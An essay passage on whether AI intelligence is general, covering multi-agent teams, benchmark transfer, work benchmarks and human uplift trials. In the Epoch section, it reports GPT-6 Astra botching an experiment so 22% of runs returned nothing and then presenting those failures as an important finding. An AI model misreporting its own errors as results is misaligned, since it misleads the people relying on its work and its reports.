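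Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). To the claim that a brain is only one piece of a larger system, he replied, "True of chimps; didn't stop humans from being much smarter than chimps." Humans and chimps share about 95% of their genetic material and live in the same world, but only humans have walked on the Moon. Yudkowsky also argued that all humans have much the same kind of brain, so we can learn little from the limits of a genius such as the mathematician John von Neumann about what a different kind of mind could do.

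Chollet also used the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that there is no general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied with the example of Laplace's rule of succession, which can be used to predict coin tosses. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it estimates the chance of another head as (*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2). This gives 72.5% after 73 heads and 27 tails, and 7.8% after 7 heads and 93 tails. A rule that always predicts 73% is slightly better for the first coin but useless for the second. Laplace's rule is therefore more general in a practical sense, though it misses patterns that people notice easily, such as strict alternation.

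The comparison with chimpanzees shows that Chollet is wrong to infer, from the fact that every mind depends on its surroundings, that a better mind would achieve little more in the same surroundings. It is weaker evidence that individual brainpower explains human achievements, because people behaved in recognisably modern ways at least 70,000 years ago but did not reach the Moon until 1969. If Boyd and colleagues are right, the human brain is most distinctive in how well it learns from other people, and the knowledge accumulated this way explains much of what humans went on to achieve.

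This helps Chollet less than it might seem to, because an AI system trained on human writing also inherits a great deal of culture and can read more of it than any person. Chollet's remark that a clever human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape" would apply to an AI that nobody had taught anything.

Yudkowsky's best example of a single system overtaking a civilisation is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything people had learned about the game over many centuries. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can create as much experience as it needs, while a medical researcher has to wait for patients to recover. Yudkowsky allows for such delays, and suggests that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up their field by only a factor of 50. That would still be an enormous change,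 so delays alone do not support Chollet's conclusion.

Yudkowsky also cites an online chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves in a forum. He takes this to show that people combine their brainpower inefficiently, because speech and writing are slow. It was only one game, and Kasparov had learned from generations of other players. Still, it is a reminder that a group can perform worse than its best member would alone.

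### Is an AI model already a society?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, take the social claim further than Chollet does. They think an intelligence explosion is possible, but expect it to come from many people and AI agents working together rather than from one giant mind. They say human intelligence is already "a collective property, not an individual one". Their example is a Sumerian scribe who keeps grain accounts without understanding what the accounts do for the economy, and they say the system was more intelligent than he was.

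They also see group reasoning inside individual AI models. When developers reward a model only for correct answers, its written reasoning increasingly resembles a conversation between people with different views who question and check one another. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and three other researchers found this in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and encouraging such exchanges improved the models' accuracy.

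This result can just as easily support the opposite conclusion. If one model can produce the whole debate, a single individual can do what seemed to need a group. People do something similar when they argue with themselves. The debate may have a social form that the model learned from human conversations, but the ability to conduct it now belongs to the model.

Siddarth and colleagues, a group of economists and computer scientists, argued in 2022 that the pursuit of autonomous AI "misconstrues the nature of intelligence" (reported in Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, 2026). Since intelligence is social and relational, they argued, developers should aim to support human creativity and cooperation. That may be a good aim, but it doesn't follow from the premise. If intelligence is social, a society of AI agents without any people might have plenty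 of it. There could also be good reasons to build AI that helps people instead of replacing them even if intelligence is individual.

### When does a team of AI agents beat one agent?

Researchers can compare individuals and groups more strictly with AI agents than with people, because they can give one agent and a team of copies the same total computing budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers together. In the other three, the agents had a coordinator, talked to each other as equals, or both.

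| Type of task | Change from one agent to the worst kind of team | Change to the best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Software repair | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, for example, average success rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a team with a coordinator. The agents could examine regulatory filings, news and other sources at the same time. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, success fell from 56.8% to 17.0% when the agents worked separately. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see.

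Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact threshold may have changed. The rank reversals between tasks are more important here, because they show that whether teams do better depends on the task.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) give a mathematical reason to expect little from teams of copies of the same agent. Let *C* be all the information available to one agent, and *M* the messages that a team's members write on the basis of *C*. The single agent could write the same messages to itself and apply whatever rule the team uses to get from *M* to an answer. So the lowest error rate achievable from *C* is never higher than the lowest achievable from *M*,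 which can lose some of the information in *C* but cannot add any.

They tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence, and limited how many tokens (fragments of words) the models could use for reasoning. With 500 tokens, a single agent averaged 39.0% and the best kind of team 38.0%. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the best kind of team averaged 37.0% and a single agent 29.0%.

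The proof assumes that one agent can hold all the information and use it perfectly. Tran and Kiela note that real models make poorer use of long or cluttered material, so teams may sometimes do better. The assumption can't hold for people, because no Netsilik hunter could have learned everything that people elsewhere knew about medicine, shipbuilding and law, and people can't merge their memories. Human groups therefore have a reason to divide up knowledge, but that reason may not apply to a team of identical AI agents.

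Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. By a standard formula, if the errors of ten agents correlate at .5, the average of their estimates is no more accurate than the average of about 1.8 independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from a small trial how many team members contribute independent evidence. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that in college physics, teams built on one model did best with two agents, and teams built on another did best with four.

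### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Much larger teams can succeed when a job divides into many pieces and a computer can check each one. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Dozens of agents running its AI model Claude wrote it in 11 days, with occasional direction from one researcher. The final proof included 29,500 intermediate theorems.

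The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform with a shared map of which statements depended on which, so each agent could see what still needed proving. This is good evidence that a group's ability depends on how it is organised as well as on its members, although Anthropic did not run a controlled comparison.

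In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and exchanged notes through an ordinary shared database. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a proof one-seventh as long as the first team's. The improvement was not necessarily due to the team's size or organisation, because the second team had a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results that the first team had already proved.

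This case can support both sides of the exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky. The agents relied on a proof that took mathematicians more than 350 years to find, a simplified account of it by three other mathematicians, and Lean's library of earlier results. The second team then built on some of the first team's work. But people had expected the computer-checked version to take years, and with these resources the agents took days.

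The proof does not show that the task was beyond a single agent. The first team wrote about six billion tokens. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one agent would need almost two years to write that many, and it would have to keep track of its progress throughout. It might manage this with a record like the one Prove2Me kept. In that case, the team's main advantage would be speed, and the shared record would matter more than the number of agents using it.

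## Do AI benchmark scores carry over to other work?

The agents that rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a completely stated problem, and a computer checked every step. Most paid work is less clearly defined, yet developers describe new AI models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. As with the street vendors' arithmetic, we can ask whether skill on these tasks transfers to other work. The simplest case is a model that works alone.

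### Do AI models have a g factor?

Researchers can treat models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests, then look for a general factor as Spearman did. David Ilić did this in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), with 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores, far more than g usually does in people. In the same year, however, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* that three factors fitted the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did. They called these factors reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

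The 85% figure is hard to compare with the human one. Psychologists usually compare people of about the same age, but a leaderboard mixes small old models with large new ones. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because older children have bigger feet and know more words.

Differences in release date can produce a high correlation between benchmarks. Suppose a model's score on each of two benchmarks depends on its release date and on an unrelated ability specific to that benchmark. If release date contributes twice the standard deviation that the specific ability does, it contributes four times the variance. The scores will then correlate at 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or .80, across all the models, but at zero among models released in the same month.

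Ilić found that the general factor correlated .49 with model size, so size alone predicts about a quarter of the variation in the factor. But newer models also learn from more and better data, which size does not measure. Many entries on such leaderboards are also modified copies of the same few models, so the 1,232 models provide much less evidence than 1,232 independent models would.

The common factor in benchmark scores is a fair summary of how models have improved over the years, but it is much weaker evidence that one current model is generally better than another, which is what an employer choosing between them needs to know. Believers in general ability can reasonably reply that, although growing feet do not improve a child's vocabulary, a single training process can improve a model's law, chemistry and programming together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, describes one model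 that fills in forms, researches topics online, analyses scientific data and tests software. This reply is only partly successful, because developers deliberately train their models on all these things, much as schools teach many subjects at once.

### One score or eighteen?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method behind it estimates an ability *C* for each model, a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, and a number *a* for how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability:

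expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model three units above it should score 95%. The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to connect them. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* points out that the resulting numbers are not tied to any real-world measure. However, they correlate with the time horizons that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates from how long tasks take people.

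The formula also implies that whenever *a* is positive, the model with the higher *C* has the higher expected score on every benchmark, so the method treats any reversal in rank as error. But some reversals seem to be real. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version of the index for software engineering, Fable led by 167 to 164, so someone choosing a model for that work by its overall score would have picked the weaker one.

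*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with a profile of each model's abilities. Its automated method rates each question's demands on 18 scales, which include attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different subjects. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If one model is stronger in reasoning and another in knowledge, their profiles can predict that their ranking will change from one task to another.

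Zhou and colleagues tested this method on 15 models and 63 tasks. It predicted success on individual questions better than two other machine-learning methods did, especially when the tasks or benchmarks were new. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the method by some of the researchers, gives an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly.

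The profiles are still good evidence that models carry abilities from one set of questions to another. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* describes how models capable of advanced mathematics could be bad at long games such as Pokémon, and the profiles may help explain why. But researchers have mostly applied the method to questions with known answers. Workplace tasks also involve software, partly relevant files and colleagues with unstated preferences, which could affect a model's performance considerably even though the method makes accurate predictions about exam-like questions.

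### Mathematics beyond the benchmarks

Mathematics provides the best evidence that skill on AI tests can carry over to something harder. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found using internal versions of Claude. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

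No model could have been trained on the answers to these problems, because none existed. This rules out the most common explanation for misleadingly high benchmark scores, that the model has seen the questions before.

AI's results in mathematics also spread quickly from one kind of problem to others. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from the problems of one man, Paul Erdős, and described mathematicians' attempts to explain what made those problems special. Two months later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. They also estimate that each result took about three hours of the computing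 that OpenAI's subscribers use, so the skill did not depend on a huge team of agents.

AI seems to be good at more than searching for counterexamples, a narrower skill than proving theorems. Only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

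A contextualist can accept all this and still point out that the settings are similar. An open problem, like an Olympiad question, has a precise statement and a clear standard of success, and the solver seldom needs to ask anyone what they meant. So the results show transfer from easy to very hard mathematics, but the setting changes less than the difficulty. Success rates also depend on which problems someone chooses. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, or 9%, whereas an earlier announcement reported a rate of 45%. And Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, at least until the last stages, so that proof is not a clear example of a model working alone.

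### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch has tested how well models do its own staff's work. In October 2026, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that each model received about the same background information as a new employee would, with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. The researchers judged the results against a rubric of requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet.

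Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that this does not mean the models could do 65% of the job, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but it produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer had drawn a simple one.

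In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors of these two. The successors were roughly level at the top of the ECI, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's work and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six reached the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

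Across the two rounds, the index tracked this kind of work only loosely among the best models. Astra led Fable by three points on the index in October, but the two were level at Epoch. The models were far apart at Epoch in November, even though they were level on the index.

Some of the gap could be luck. Suppose the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. With 11 tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error on the average difference is about 17 points either way, as large as the gap. One employer's tasks are also a narrow sample of work. The result is a good reason not to assume that models with equal index scores will be equally useful, but it is weak evidence of how much they usually differ.

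The finding that no model met the standard also makes the job look more resistant to AI than it is, because Hong and colleagues left out work that AI could do. They dropped a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

A gap between benchmarks and work can also arise without poor transfer, because a piece of work may have to meet several requirements at once. If it has ten independent requirements and a model meets each 65% of the time, the model will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. At 82% the figure is 14%, and at 95% it is 60%. Real requirements will be related, so these numbers are only a rough guide. But when work has to meet every requirement, a fairly capable model can be almost useless, and a moderate improvement can then make it useful quite suddenly.

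### From 2.5% to 41.3% of freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) applies a strict standard to a wider range of work. It has 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, mostly in areas like 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI succeeds on a project only if its version is at least as good. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects averaged 29 hours of human work and $600. One project, a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations, took its freelancer 60 hours.

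| Date | Model | Projects done at least as well as the professional |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The mid-2026 results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. Anthropic published the November results when it released Fable 5.2.

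In October 2025, AI models were excellent at exam questions but succeeded at freelance work only 2.5% of the time. Thirteen months later, the best model succeeded on about 99 of the 240 projects, or 41%. The early score was accurate for its date, but it was not evidence of a lasting limit on how well benchmark skill carries over to real projects.

The later RLI results also fit the ECI better than Epoch's office tasks do. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same ECI score in October (169), and they score about the same on the RLI. Fable 5.2 scores higher than either model on both measures.

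But rising scores do not by themselves prove that a model's skills carry over to other work. The models may have become more able in general, or developers may have trained them on more work of this kind. Video games provide a small test. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. The game is nearly ten years old, so Epoch's researchers also had models play its sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, Astra won 35% of games in the sequel and 17% in the original. Mantell and Stewart note that the sequel's hardest setting is easier, and the best human players also win more often there (about 95% of games, against 85% in the original). Even so, Astra had a skill it could use in a newer game it had less information about.

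In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that AI could not do any of a set of tasks from his own job. When asked to move an article from Google Docs to two websites, it moved some of the text but made a mess of the footnotes. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he estimated a 10% chance that AI would be able to do this task by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. A person would find the task tedious rather than difficult, which shows that human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide to what AI can do at a given date.

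### What happens when only the scaffold changes?

The RLI's scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model. Brand and Burnham explain that agents in the first round had one hour per project and little relevant software. One scaffold ran on Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not work, so agents had to use less capable substitutes. Another relied on a separate AI model to make videos, and any agent that used that model was limited by its poor handling of written words.

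The testers later installed more software and allowed much more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so the first scaffold was not the main reason for the low scores. The mid-2026 round used both newer models and an even stronger scaffold, so its results don't show exactly how much each contributed. Running an old model in the new scaffold would show this.

Changing the scaffold while keeping the same model can also change scores on other benchmarks. In *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025), Epoch reported that switching scaffolds moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by up to 11 percentage points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. GPT-6 Astra gained even more on ARC-AGI-3 from a scaffold that kept its reasoning. Differences this large often exceed the gaps between leading models.

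More resources do not always improve a model's performance. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, one of the largest studies of the question, tested nine models on nine benchmarks in over 21,000 runs (cited in Yi, Liu and colleagues, *UpBench*, 2025). Setting a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most of the study's comparisons.

Time limits can matter as much as tools. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. A one-hour limit would probably widen the gap in scores, because Sol would often run out of time.

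If a better scaffold raises every model's score by about the same amount, the models' ranking still reflects something about the models themselves. If it helps some models much more than others, the scores reflect the combination of model and scaffold, as Barack and Jaegle would expect. The figures for GPT-5 and Kimi suggest some of both, since changing the scaffold affected both models strongly but not equally.

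### Do benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

A benchmark called a reasoning test may also test reading, general knowledge or the ability to put an answer in the right format. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences. They concluded that problems with definitions, tasks and scoring often undermined the claims people made from the results. Many benchmarks were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or safety, but lacked a clear and agreed definition of it. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests for comparing models, so for the rest, readers cannot tell whether one model's small lead over another is real.

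These failures of construct validity weaken both sides' evidence. If two tests of "reasoning" partly measure reading, their scores will correlate because both require it, making the general factor look stronger than it is. But a poor result in a new setting might come from a bad test rather than an ability that failed to carry over.

Benchmarks built from real work have this problem too, because their makers have to choose jobs that are easy to grade. Yi and colleagues took 322 jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. They kept only fixed-price jobs with one deadline and clear requirements, and describe them as simple and well defined. This excludes work in which the client changes their mind, and a model's success on the selected jobs is weak evidence of how it would handle such work.

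Brand and Burnham's comparison of three work benchmarks in February 2026 shows how much such choices matter:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Average human time | Materials supplied | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | Design, video, audio and similar | 29 hours | Only what the task needs | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | Many irrelevant files as well | 30% |
| GDPval | 44 occupations | 7 hours | Only what the task needs | 74% |

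APEX-Agents has the shortest jobs of the three benchmarks but not the highest scores, so length alone does not decide how hard a job is for AI. Its messy folders may be one reason, but its tasks were also revised to make them harder. The grading differs too. APEX-Agents graders used a rubric, whereas GDPval counts work that judges like at least as much as a professional's. The three percentages therefore measure different things, and the differences between them cannot all be due to the setting. All three benchmarks give the model one set of instructions and no chance to ask questions.

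*Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that a final result may not be enough to judge an agent. Two programming agents might both pass a set of tests, one by finding the fault and the other with a fragile patch that nobody else can maintain. A benchmark that records only the pass doesn't measure this difference, which appears when someone next has to change the program.

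Benchmark makers also have to decide which work to include. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) chose 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design and finance, where they expect the best models to matter most. They left out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was weak at software engineering.

A public benchmark can also lose value as developers train for it. Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, compared five models on the public version of GDPval and on an extended version that it keeps private:

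| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Fable 5 is last on the public tasks and first on the private ones. The correlation between public and private scores is −.63 with Fable 5 included and +.70 without it. Five models are far too few for a reliable correlation, and the other four differ by only 1.5 points on the public tasks, so range restriction applies here as it does to job applicants. The lower private scores could mean that the models had practised on the public tasks, or that the private tasks are harder. Fable 5's reversal deserves attention, but it does not show that public scores are useless in general.

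### What data would separate the two views?

A better test would compare perhaps twenty models released within a few months of each other, so that differences in age could not produce the correlations. Each model would do several kinds of work for several employers, in at least two scaffolds, and attempt each task more than once. Some of the work would have to be unlike anything in public benchmarks or anything developers are known to train for.

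Scores would then differ for four reasons: some models do better everywhere, some work is harder for every model, some models suit particular work, and some variation is luck. Researchers could use repeated attempts to estimate the luck and remove it. The expected correlation between models' scores in two settings would be *G* ÷ (*G* + *S*), where *G* is the variance from differences between models that hold in every setting and *S* is the variance from differences specific to one setting.

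| | *G* | *S* | Correlation | Chance that the better of two models in one setting is also better in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly general | 80 | 20 | .80 | about 80% |
| Mostly specific to the setting | 20 | 80 | .20 | about 56% |

A result like the top row, across very different kinds of work, would be strong evidence that models have a general ability that carries over from one kind to another. The bottom row would mean that an overall score is little better than chance for choosing between current models, even if it tracks progress from year to year well. Epoch's study covers only one employer, and the RLI covers many clients but includes no unclear instructions.

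Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would also show whether *S* shrinks as they improve. If *S* shrank even for work that developers had not trained models to do, the reversals of 2026 would look like a stage in AI's development. If models caught up only where developers had trained them, the skill would have come from practice in each setting, as the working children's arithmetic did.

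## Does an AI system's skill when tested alone predict its results with people?

Most benchmarks test an AI model alone, but people usually describe a problem to the model in their own words, read its answer and decide what to do about it. Researchers call how much better people do with an AI system than without it "uplift". If a model's ability carries over to work with people, models that score well alone should also provide a lot of uplift. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and programming.

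### A medical trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known trial of medical advice from AI. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone at home with a health problem and agreed on the right course of action for each. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. Adults in the UK then each played the patient in up to two scenarios. They listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

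The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three AI models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most people in the control group used internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
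| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

When tested alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but the people using them did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the AI users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. Participants chose the right action about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and using a model made no detectable difference.

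### Where the information was lost

Some participants left out information the models could have used. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time, 26 percentage points less than when they had the full scenario. Bean and his colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important details. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

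The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also failed to use correct suggestions. In at least about half of the conversations where the model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant did not list one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

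Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when tested alone and most often in conversation. This may be due to chance, since the margins of error for the conversation results are about six points either way. Its lead in conversation did not help its users, who listed the fewest relevant conditions on average.

One explanation is that the test with full scenarios left out part of medical skill. Doctors ask questions because patients don't know which symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study in which doctors reached the diagnosis they finally accepted for 66 of 80 new outpatients after just reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history. A model that receives a complete scenario does not have to take a history, so the 94.9% measures diagnosis from good notes rather than the ability to run a consultation, which is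 a problem of construct validity. As with GPT-6 Astra's scaffolds, the results do not settle whether the skill belongs to the model alone or to the model together with the doctors' well-written notes.

### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. An exam question supplies the important symptoms and a list of possible answers, and the model doesn't have to persuade anyone, so the test skips both stages at which the trial's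 participants lost information.

The researchers also had another AI model play the patient in 300 conversations, but the results did not match those of the human participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human participants. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never. The simulations weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard when choosing what to do, but did not predict which they would find hard when naming conditions. A likely reason is that an AI patient has its whole script available and describes it clearly, in much the same way each time.

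These comparisons cover only ten scenarios per model, so the simulations could be somewhat more informative than they appear. Three models are also too few to show whether the model that scores best alone is usually the most helpful to people. The trial shows that a high score does not guarantee uplift, but scores and uplift could still be correlated.

The participants were also acting as patients. They received £2.25 each and had no pain or fear to make them concentrate, so real patients might take more care. But the participants had a written account of their symptoms to copy from, which real patients lack.

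### Microsoft's simulated patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* with a much better result for AI. The system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general physicians who could use reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

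An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the test. The AI system or physician starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. Another AI model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If a requested test is not in the file, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would suggest that the test was unnecessary.

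MAI-DxO is a scaffold that makes one AI model play five doctors, who between them keep a list of likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading theory, watch the cost and check the work. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that much of the system's success comes from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without the scaffold, at an estimated $7,850 per case for tests and visits. With the scaffold, it scored 79.9% at $2,397 per case, so the main benefit for o3 was cheaper diagnosis.

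This test, unlike an exam, measures whether an AI system can decide what to ask. That addresses part of the concern from Bean's trial, in which the models often accepted incomplete information. But the Gatekeeper is easier to question than a real patient, who may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or be too embarrassed to answer. It answers direct questions accurately and in clinical language, and when physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, they flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate. MAI-DxO also gives the final diagnosis itself, so the test leaves out the possibility that a person ignores its advice.

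The two studies are therefore compatible. Microsoft's shows that AI can reach a diagnosis by asking questions when the answers are reliable, and Bean's shows what happened when members of the public had to supply the facts and judge the advice. Neither study followed people who were actually ill. The comparison with physicians is also less favourable to AI than it looks from the percentages, because general physicians would normally send such difficult cases to specialists or a team. Park Jeong-min (2026) reports for the South Korean site iNews24 that Microsoft has arranged with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study real patients.

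### Software developers who won't work without AI

In programming, researchers can measure uplift as time saved. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced developers of open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and change). The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. AI models already did well on software-repair tests at the time, so their skill when tested alone was again a poor guide to uplift.

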